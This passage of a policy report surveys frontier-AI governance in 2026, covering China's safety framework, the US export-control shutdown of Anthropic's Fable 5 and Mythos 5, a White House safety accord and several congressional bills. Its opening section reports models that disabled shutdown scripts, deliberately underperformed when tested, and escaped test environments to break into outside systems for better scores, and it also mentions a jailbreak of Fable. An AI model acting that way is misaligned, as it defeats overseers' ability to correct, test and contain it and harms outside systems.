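Chinese officials have discussed severe risks in guidance separate from the filing test. TC260 published the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and The Straits Times reported that the framework did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

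The third version appeared on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says some of these dangers have already occurred. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts and models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test. It also describes models escaping isolated test environments and breaking into real outside systems to improve their scores. This closely matches the attack on Hugging Face, though the passage names no company. The preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself in ways that people may not be able to predict or control.

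These are the subjects missing from the 31 risks, but the framework does not make them conditions of release. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the 2025 version was not binding, but suggested it could preview later standards and perhaps regulation.

There are some signs that China is paying more attention to frontier AI risks. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that TC260 had set up a working group on AI safety and that a major state-backed testing institution had added frontier risks to its benchmark. In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines on AI agents that call on developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. The law has changed less. An earlier issue of the newsletter found that a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, and that official guidelines on responding to AI emergencies mentioned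 frontier risks only briefly.

Observers also interpret the political signals differently. In mid-November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that others may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and that it did not call for slowing down. Since no binding rule has followed, it is safer for now to treat the essay as opinion.

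### The promise of a broader law

China still has no comprehensive national AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the planning agency, announced that the government would speed up work on one (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). The justice minister had made a similar promise in March, as had Jiang in July.

Wang also promised safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI. These could greatly change the present system if they covered training, testing and internal use, which the filing duty does not. Caixin reported no date for the law and no details of what the standards would test.

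The government would also have to decide who runs any test for severe risks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* observes that no single American institution is clearly responsible for model evaluation, and describes China's problem as similar but structured differently. It lists Chinese bodies including the CAC, the planning agency, the industry and science ministries, the security services and the army.

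## The United States government's review of new models in 2026

No federal law requires companies to show a frontier model to the American government before they release it. President Joe Biden came closest to such a rule in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report their training activities, protection of model weights and red-teaming results, but let them release a model whatever the results. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, leaving only voluntary testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in August 2024 to give the Commerce Department's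 AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

### The order of 2 June

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

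The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. A company could ask whether a model it was developing was covered, give the government early access, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive the model before everyone else. The main purpose was to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find weaknesses in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operators need time to fix them before attackers can use the model.

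Under the order, the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. Many summaries incorrectly describe this as 30 days before public release. If a company planned to give its model to partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government could have it from 2 August, almost two months before the public. A draft that the White House rejected in May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

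The order gave no official the power to approve or block a model. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could therefore decline to take part, or do badly on the benchmark and release the model anyway. The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could guide a novice through growing a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

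This disclaimer applied only to the order's section on frontier models. Officials could still use powers they already had under other laws, and they used one of those powers ten days later.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes Mythos 5 as having powerful hacking abilities and Fable 5 as essentially the same model with safeguards for public use. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private specialists. No official had the authority to clear a model, and Anthropic claimed only that the government had helped with the testing, but CEPA, a think tank, later described Fable as "reviewed and cleared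 by the government".

*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says that soon after the release, a researcher at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed it on to officials. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

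At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

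*Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the newsletter Transformer, argued that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to get the models off the market altogether. This is plausible, since one official told Axios that the administration had already tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, but nobody has published evidence that this was their intention.

### Is using a model an export?

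Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The bureau had regularly sent such letters to American chip companies about sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that this was also the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

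Bloomberg, not Commerce, published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examined the two provisions Commerce had cited. One controls exports for military-intelligence uses in a group of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Commerce applied it to foreigners from every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use. The other, which fits the case better, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

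Both provisions still require an export. Anthropic runs its models on its own servers, so customers receive answers but never the model's weights. Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the export-control bureau said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology itself, and the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The Harvard essay concludes that treating a chatbot's reply as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

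Commerce could argue that a foreign company can use a model's answers to train a copy, so access amounts to a slow transfer of the technology. The essay compares this with ordinary software, where the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein, a law professor who wrote before the letter became public, thought the legal theory was at least plausible. An answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself be controlled "technology", whether or not the model is. However, Commerce restricted entire models, not particular answers. Rozenshtein also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because those controls had not traditionally covered it.

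No court had ruled on the question when Commerce lifted the controls. A company called Legion Legaltech had sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that an AI model's output is "informational material", which is protected from some economic restrictions. Anthropic obeyed the letter and negotiated.

### Three different reasons

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave no details of the security concern in his letter. Anthropic said that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company had seen the jailbreak uncover a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without one.

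Officials, mostly speaking anonymously or after the event, gave at least three explanations:

- **The flaw was dangerous.** Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".
- **Anthropic behaved badly.** A senior official blamed its "recklessness" in responding to the problem, as Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported.
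- **The government was not ready.** An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems.

Each explanation implies a different condition for bringing the model back. Anthropic could fix a flaw or apologise for its conduct, but it could do little about the security of government computers.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, defended the decision at a House hearing in July. He told members it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When they asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for assessing models. The government has not published that assessment.

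Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether Sacks or Anthropic described the jailbreak correctly. The little independent evidence favours Anthropic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the controls, quoted a cybersecurity researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought the people behind them were asking "questions normal defenders would ask AI". But people who want to fix flaws can start with the same request as people who want to exploit them, so a harmless-looking demonstration does not prove that the jailbreak was harmless.

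### The way back

Commerce restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to a list of "trusted partners", including major American companies and government agencies, and to let its foreign employees use the model. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place.

On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned the next day. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic promised in return to look for and address security problems without being asked, to help write standards for later models, and to report malicious use to the government. Bove (2026) reported in Fortune that Lutnick described the negotiations as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

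These three commitments are modest for a company that had lost its best models for 18 days. Anthropic already monitored Fable for attacks and kept customer data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. None of the commitments required it to get permission for its next model. Either the negotiations fixed something that neither side has described, or the original danger was smaller than officials had claimed.

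Meanwhile, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of Commerce's first concession to Anthropic, the company said that, at the government's request, it would start with a small group of vetted partners. It gave the authorities the partners' details, according to The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026). The Information reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026).

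OpenAI received a request rather than a licensing order, but it had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's newest models in one evening. According to Sacks, that company had first refused a similar request.

### An unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, about two days after the deadline in Trump's order. A White House official confirmed this but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House invited companies to discuss the framework the next day. The framework reportedly exempts some open-weight models, but the White House had still not published it in September.

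There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. Companies that knew the exact hacking problems could train a model to fail them, and attackers could use a detailed list of what the NSA fears most. These reasons do not apply to the rest of the framework, so the public could safely know how long a review lasts, who conducts it and what happens after a worrying result.

Ami Bera, a California Democrat, had already asked Kessler in the House whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. The president's order describes the framework as voluntary, but Kessler was threatening companies that stayed out, and he could carry out the threat.

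### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration turned next to the companies' own safety practices. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, did not sign. The signers promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

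The Super Intelligence Force, a new task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, began work in October. It told companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December each company must hire an external safety auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports these dates from a White House statement and lists SpaceX, xAI's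 parent company, as the sixth signer.

The accord is not binding, so "must" overstates the companies' obligation. It calls for them to hire auditors by the end of the year, but it sets no deadline for completing the audits. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, release a new model in January and receive the first audit report in the summer. Illinois will require annual audits starting in 2028 and will be able to enforce them.

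### Do companies need approval?

In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Hashim, Irwin and Ford described a Senate bill that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They wrote that it would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. In June, Transformer, which published their article, had made the stronger claim that companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model.

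The legal position is easier to judge when each step is set beside what it rests on.

| Step | Basis | Could a company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's reporting rule, 2023 to 2025 | Law | No |
| Testing agreements from 2024 | Agreement | Yes |
| Early access under the June order and August framework | Agreement, backed by Kessler's warning | Yes, at the risk of export controls |
| Licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, in a use that no court had tested | Only by risking penalties or winning in court |
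| Anthropic's commitments of 30 June | Agreement, made while the controls were in force | Yes, but the controls might have stayed |
| Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | Pressure | Yes, in law |
| Safety accord and its deadlines | Agreement, under political pressure | Yes |

The events of June support Transformer's claim. Anthropic could not offer its models to foreigners without a licence, and in practice it could not offer them to Americans either. Altman said officials were approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. Another AI developer would have been unwise to release a model that month over the government's objection.

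Anthropic launched Fable without government approval, which it did not need. The Commerce Department acted only after the launch, and if it had done nothing, Fable would have stayed on sale. The department's action was therefore closer to a stop order, the fourth point on the scale of duties, than to an approval requirement, the fifth.

Approval would also have given Anthropic a decision to rely on. The company let the government test Fable before launch and still lost the model within days. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug, but it has to cite evidence and follow a procedure.

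The December claim is therefore too broad. Commerce required approval for Anthropic's two models between 12 and 30 June, and officials had an informal say over GPT-5.6's first customers. These episodes show that the government can block a release and that companies take its requests seriously, but not that every developer must wait for approval.

### Speed without a procedure

The government's informal methods were fast. Commerce got two models off the market on a Friday evening. The European Commission has a written power to order a withdrawal, but four months after that power took effect, it had sent only requests for information. If Fable had given amateurs a working cyberweapon, a delay of even a few days could have done serious harm. The administration could also adjust its demands as it learned more. It restored access for trusted partners before the public and asked OpenAI for a limited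 launch instead of a shutdown. CEPA, though critical of the Fable order, acknowledged that voluntary frameworks may need tools with "real coercive weight" behind them.

An agency that must act quickly can still publish its reasons a week later. Because Commerce never said what made the jailbreak unacceptable, other developers could not check whether their own models had the same problem. Anthropic argued that if the government withdrew every model with a narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but officials have not published a narrower standard that would prove it wrong. This uncertainty also gives companies a strong reason to accept whatever officials ask for in private.

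The unequal treatment is harder to judge. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking abilities. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the Defense Department designated the company a "supply chain risk" in February after Anthropic resisted demands to let its models be used for autonomous killing or spying on Americans. A court temporarily blocked the resulting sanctions. When the government imposed the export controls, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated them as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic.

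The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials cared about models' hacking abilities and not only about Anthropic. Sacks's account would also explain why the government treated the two companies differently, since OpenAI agreed to a request and Anthropic allegedly did not. But without a published standard, nobody can show that the government would have treated a friendlier company the way it treated Anthropic, and Hegseth's remark is a reason to doubt that it would have.

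Anthropic had no clear route of appeal except a lawsuit. The June order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Kessler told the House that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications but do not have to approve the letter that makes a licence necessary. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that applied to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

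Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, proposed a process that would keep some of the current speed. An agency could restrict a model, but it would have to support the restriction with an independently validated finding and a written decision, which a court could review. If the agency missed its deadlines, the restriction would lapse. Commerce could still have stopped Fable on 12 June under those rules, but it would then have had to justify the decision.

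## The bills before the US Congress in late 2026

Several members of Congress want a statute to replace the administration's improvised handling of new models. Their proposals range from requiring published reports to requiring approval before a model's release. None had become law as of early December 2026.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a sponsor. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. The oldest of the four is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard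 Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

The table compares the bills, using the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues compared the three newer bills on 4 December, and ObjectSecurity, a company, summarised the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A dash marks a point that neither source specifies.

| | FRONTIER Act (July) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
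| Who tests? | The developer; a licensed private body also assesses the largest developers | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company | The Energy Department |
| Against what standard? | The developer's framework; for the largest, benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Whatever approval requires | Safety standards set by government | Standardised tests, with no pass mark |
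| Before which step? | Model report due by release; outside assessments follow their own schedule | Release | Internal use and release | Release |
| Who decides? | The developer, unless Commerce issues an emergency order | The government | The developer, within the standards, unless Commerce blocks the model | The developer, once it has met the programme's obligations |
| How long may it take? | No review to wait for; emergency orders last up to 45 days, then 90 at a time | – | – | – |
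| What if the regulator is silent? | Release goes ahead | Release waits | Release can go ahead if the model meets the standards | Release can go ahead if the developer has complied |
| When do duties begin? | Emergency powers at once, frameworks after a year, outside assessments later | – | Emergency powers almost at once, most duties after 18 months | – |

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

*The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Four more members from both parties joined Obernolte and Trahan as sponsors. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that the sponsors turned the draft into a bill in seven weeks, which is fast for Congress.

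Much of the bill resembles California's SB 53. Like that law, it would require a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to produce a report by the time it releases a new model. The company would run the tests and decide whether to release the model, and no official would have to see the results first.

The bill is stricter than SB 53 in several ways. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review them every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls this rule-making authority "narrow", so the Under Secretary probably could not use it to demand a particular safeguard. A company that redacted a published document would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, which California only requires it to keep.

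The House text also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. It counts stolen model weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt, and the company must report them within 72 hours. OpenAI would almost certainly have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face.

An outside auditor would review each large developer every year, describing any serious departures from the developer's framework and assessing the company's internal controls. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. As in Illinois, the audit would not examine whether the framework was any good.

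### How independent verification organisations would work

The largest developers would face a second, more demanding review. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body with a federal licence, to judge whether its framework and safeguards were adequate. The review would also cover risks from internal use.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could approve the application only after finding the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. The developer would then have to give the organisation access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

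Reports would follow a fixed schedule:

1. At least every six months, the organisation sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing any weaknesses and the corrections it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the company describes what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within another 7 days, the organisation gives its opinion on whether those actions are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.

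If a new model or new information undermined an earlier finding, the organisation would have seven days to send a special report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident.

The organisation would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is likely to produce $50 billion of benefits but has a one-in-100 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model would pass. Many people would refuse a one-in-100 chance of a disaster on that scale, especially if the benefits went mainly to the company and its customers. The bill doesn't explain how to compare deaths with economic gains.

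The bill also does not require a company to wait for a favourable opinion before releasing a model. The company must respond to the recommendations but does not have to carry them out. The Under Secretary's regulations would have to deal with "circumstances mandating corrective action". This might close the gap, but the phrase could refer to corrections by the verification organisations themselves.

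Each developer would choose its own organisation, so organisations might be lenient to win customers. To discourage this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke an organisation's licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The organisation could keep its licence if it had found the flaw and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This gives organisations a strong reason to report problems, but the penalty might come only after a failure. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report annually on whether there were enough independent organisations.

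### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verification organisation that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary's order would take effect as soon as the company received it.

The bill defines an imminent risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, these definitions would let the Secretary act whenever such a risk existed, even if the harm was not expected soon. A court might reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost meaningless.

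The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. It would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to reach a decision within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. To keep the model off the market after that, the Secretary would need to issue a final order, supported by a written finding of fact. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, but only with a new finding each time.

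This procedure addresses many of the complaints about the Commerce Department's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Secretary would have to explain the risk, set conditions for lifting the order, notify Congress within three days, and publish final orders with any necessary redactions.

Until a final order replaced a provisional one, a company could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before a judge heard a challenge on other grounds. The hearing officer would also work for the Secretary, whose order was in dispute.

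The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use export controls for that purpose, but they could still try to use them for another stated reason. In June they gave at least three such reasons.

A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed it on the day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan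 bill* (2026).

### State laws and Trahan's revision

The July bill would have preempted, or overridden, many state laws on frontier AI. The June discussion draft had proposed doing so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

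In July, the sponsors limited preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits related to those risks, and incident reporting. They set no end date for the preemption. States could still enforce child-protection laws and general laws that did not target AI developers. State attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal reporting and assessment rules.

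The clause bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. The sponsors' summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of laws they had in mind, which would weaken a state's argument that its existing duties were not new.

A ban on unsafe releases, like the one New York repealed, does not obviously fall under any of the three subjects. The July bill might therefore have stopped California from requiring a safety framework but not from banning a dangerous release, a result the sponsors probably did not intend.

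ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the preemption was permanent and would begin immediately, while the market for verification organisations would take years to develop. The bill's deadlines support this objection. If the bill had become law on 1 January 2027, states would have lost their powers over the three subjects that day, but developers would have had until January 2028 to publish federal frameworks. If the Under Secretary had licensed the first verification organisation that month, the largest developers would have had another year to hire one.

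ARI also feared that courts would apply the clause to ordinary safety laws for patients and consumers. The incident-reporting section gives some reason for concern because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophes. A company might argue that a state could not require it to report injuries that its medical chatbot caused.

Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised bill no longer preempts stronger state laws. It still relies on verification organisations and lets the government block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan has said she is still in talks with Obernolte, who is not formally on the new bill. Dropping preemption removes a major objection from safety groups, but the bill may lose the support of companies that wanted one national rule.

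### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act as part of what his office called a "major AI safety package" in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which puts it at the fifth point on the scale of duties.

Schiff's bill would have independent verification organisations do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act. Under Trahan and Obernolte's July bill, a model would stay on sale after a bad report unless the Secretary found an emergency. Schiff's bill, by contrast, would let the government refuse approval without proving that a disaster was imminent, and the company could not release the model while it waited for a decision.

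A deadline would shorten the delays that a short-staffed regulator causes, but if the law made approval automatic after, say, 60 days without a response, some models would be deployed without being examined.

In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) argued that Congress had failed to regulate social media and should not let another industry regulate itself. The bill that Hashim and colleagues describe would require approval before release, which would not by itself stop a company from using a dangerous model internally.

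### The SAFE AI Act draft

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also includes liability rules for harm to third parties.

This is close to an approval system, but the published comparison describes a power to block models rather than a general duty to wait for permission. A company whose model met the standards could apparently release it if the Secretary did nothing. This arrangement combines binding standards with a stop order, which places it at the fourth point on the scale.

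The standards matter because they address dangers that are serious but not imminent. Under the July FRONTIER Act, if a verification organisation found a company's safeguards inadequate but found no imminent risk, the company could still release the model. Under the SAFE draft, the same model could be held back solely for failing a government standard.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require a company to set and follow limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources it puts into development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which, according to Hashim and colleagues, would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. None of the laws in force in California, the EU or China gives a regulator such an explicit power over the pace of development.

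Growth in capabilities is hard to measure, though. A model may improve quickly at mathematics and hardly at all at biology, and a company might split one large advance into several small ones. CAISI would have to choose its measurements carefully to stop companies from getting around the limits.

Hashim considers this the strongest of the three newer bills but thinks its biggest problem is delay. The Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. If the draft became law in March 2027, the ordinary testing rules would start in September 2028. Companies could release several generations of models in between.

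The sponsors published an outline on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs described the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy, a Utah Republican, argued that companies should show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts and working with the relevant committees, so the text may change before they introduce it.

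### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would put the Department of Energy in charge of testing. The department would run standardised and sometimes classified tests, and have testers attack the models as a determined adversary might. According to ObjectSecurity, a developer could not release a covered model without complying with the programme's obligations.

The bill requires the developer to take part in testing before release but does not require the model to pass, so it is not an approval requirement. Once the developer has given the department what it requires, it appears to be free to release a model even if the results are alarming. The bill therefore makes the duty to test and report, the second point on the scale, a condition of release. If the department asked for nothing, the developer would have little to comply with.

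The senators intended the programme to inform a later, stronger law. The bill, as copied on congress.wiki, would give the Energy Secretary 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent framework. The programme would also study whether AI could become superintelligent or escape human control, and suggest ways for the government to prevent or manage this, including "potential nationalization". Congress.wiki lists the bill as introduced in the Senate, and Congress has not enacted it.

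The bill goes further than the FRONTIER Act in testing, since the government would test the models itself and companies could not refuse. However, ObjectSecurity's summary describes no power to block a compliant company's model, which makes the bill weaker in that respect.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic has been circulating its own draft AI safety bill among members of Congress. Politico published the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A spokesperson called the bill's contents "sensible policies" that the company had been promoting since June.

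Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk of one of the listed kinds would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The July FRONTIER Act uses almost the same numbers but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws.

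Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. If Congress lets the government act only above a high threshold, officials may lose the broader powers they have today.

That concern is fair, but it also applies to Obernolte and Trahan's July FRONTIER Act, which would likewise stop officials from using other laws to block a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The bills differ more in the provisions around the emergency power, since the FRONTIER Act has detailed rules for licensing evaluators and judging a company's safeguards.

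Gold described Anthropic as on the defensive over its leaked AI bill (*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, 2026). On 20 October, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic would revise the draft (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

### One model under each proposal

Suppose each bill has been law long enough for all its duties to apply, and one of the largest developers finishes training a model in March. Tests show that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, and that the company's filters block 97% of requests for such help. The company wants to give the model to its staff in April and release it to the public in May.

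**FRONTIER Act, July version.** The staff can start in April, and the company covers the risk in its next quarterly summary to the Under Secretary. The verification organisation decides that the new model undermines its last assessment and sends a special report. Within three weeks, the Under Secretary receives the company's response and the organisation's opinion that the filters are still too weak. The company can still release the model in May if its own framework allows this and it publishes the test results. Only an emergency order would stop the release. Trahan's revision would allow a stronger state law to block it.

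Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the company gives the Energy Department the access it asks for. The department's testers get past the filters more often than the company did and report this result. Since the company has complied with the programme, it can still release the model in May.

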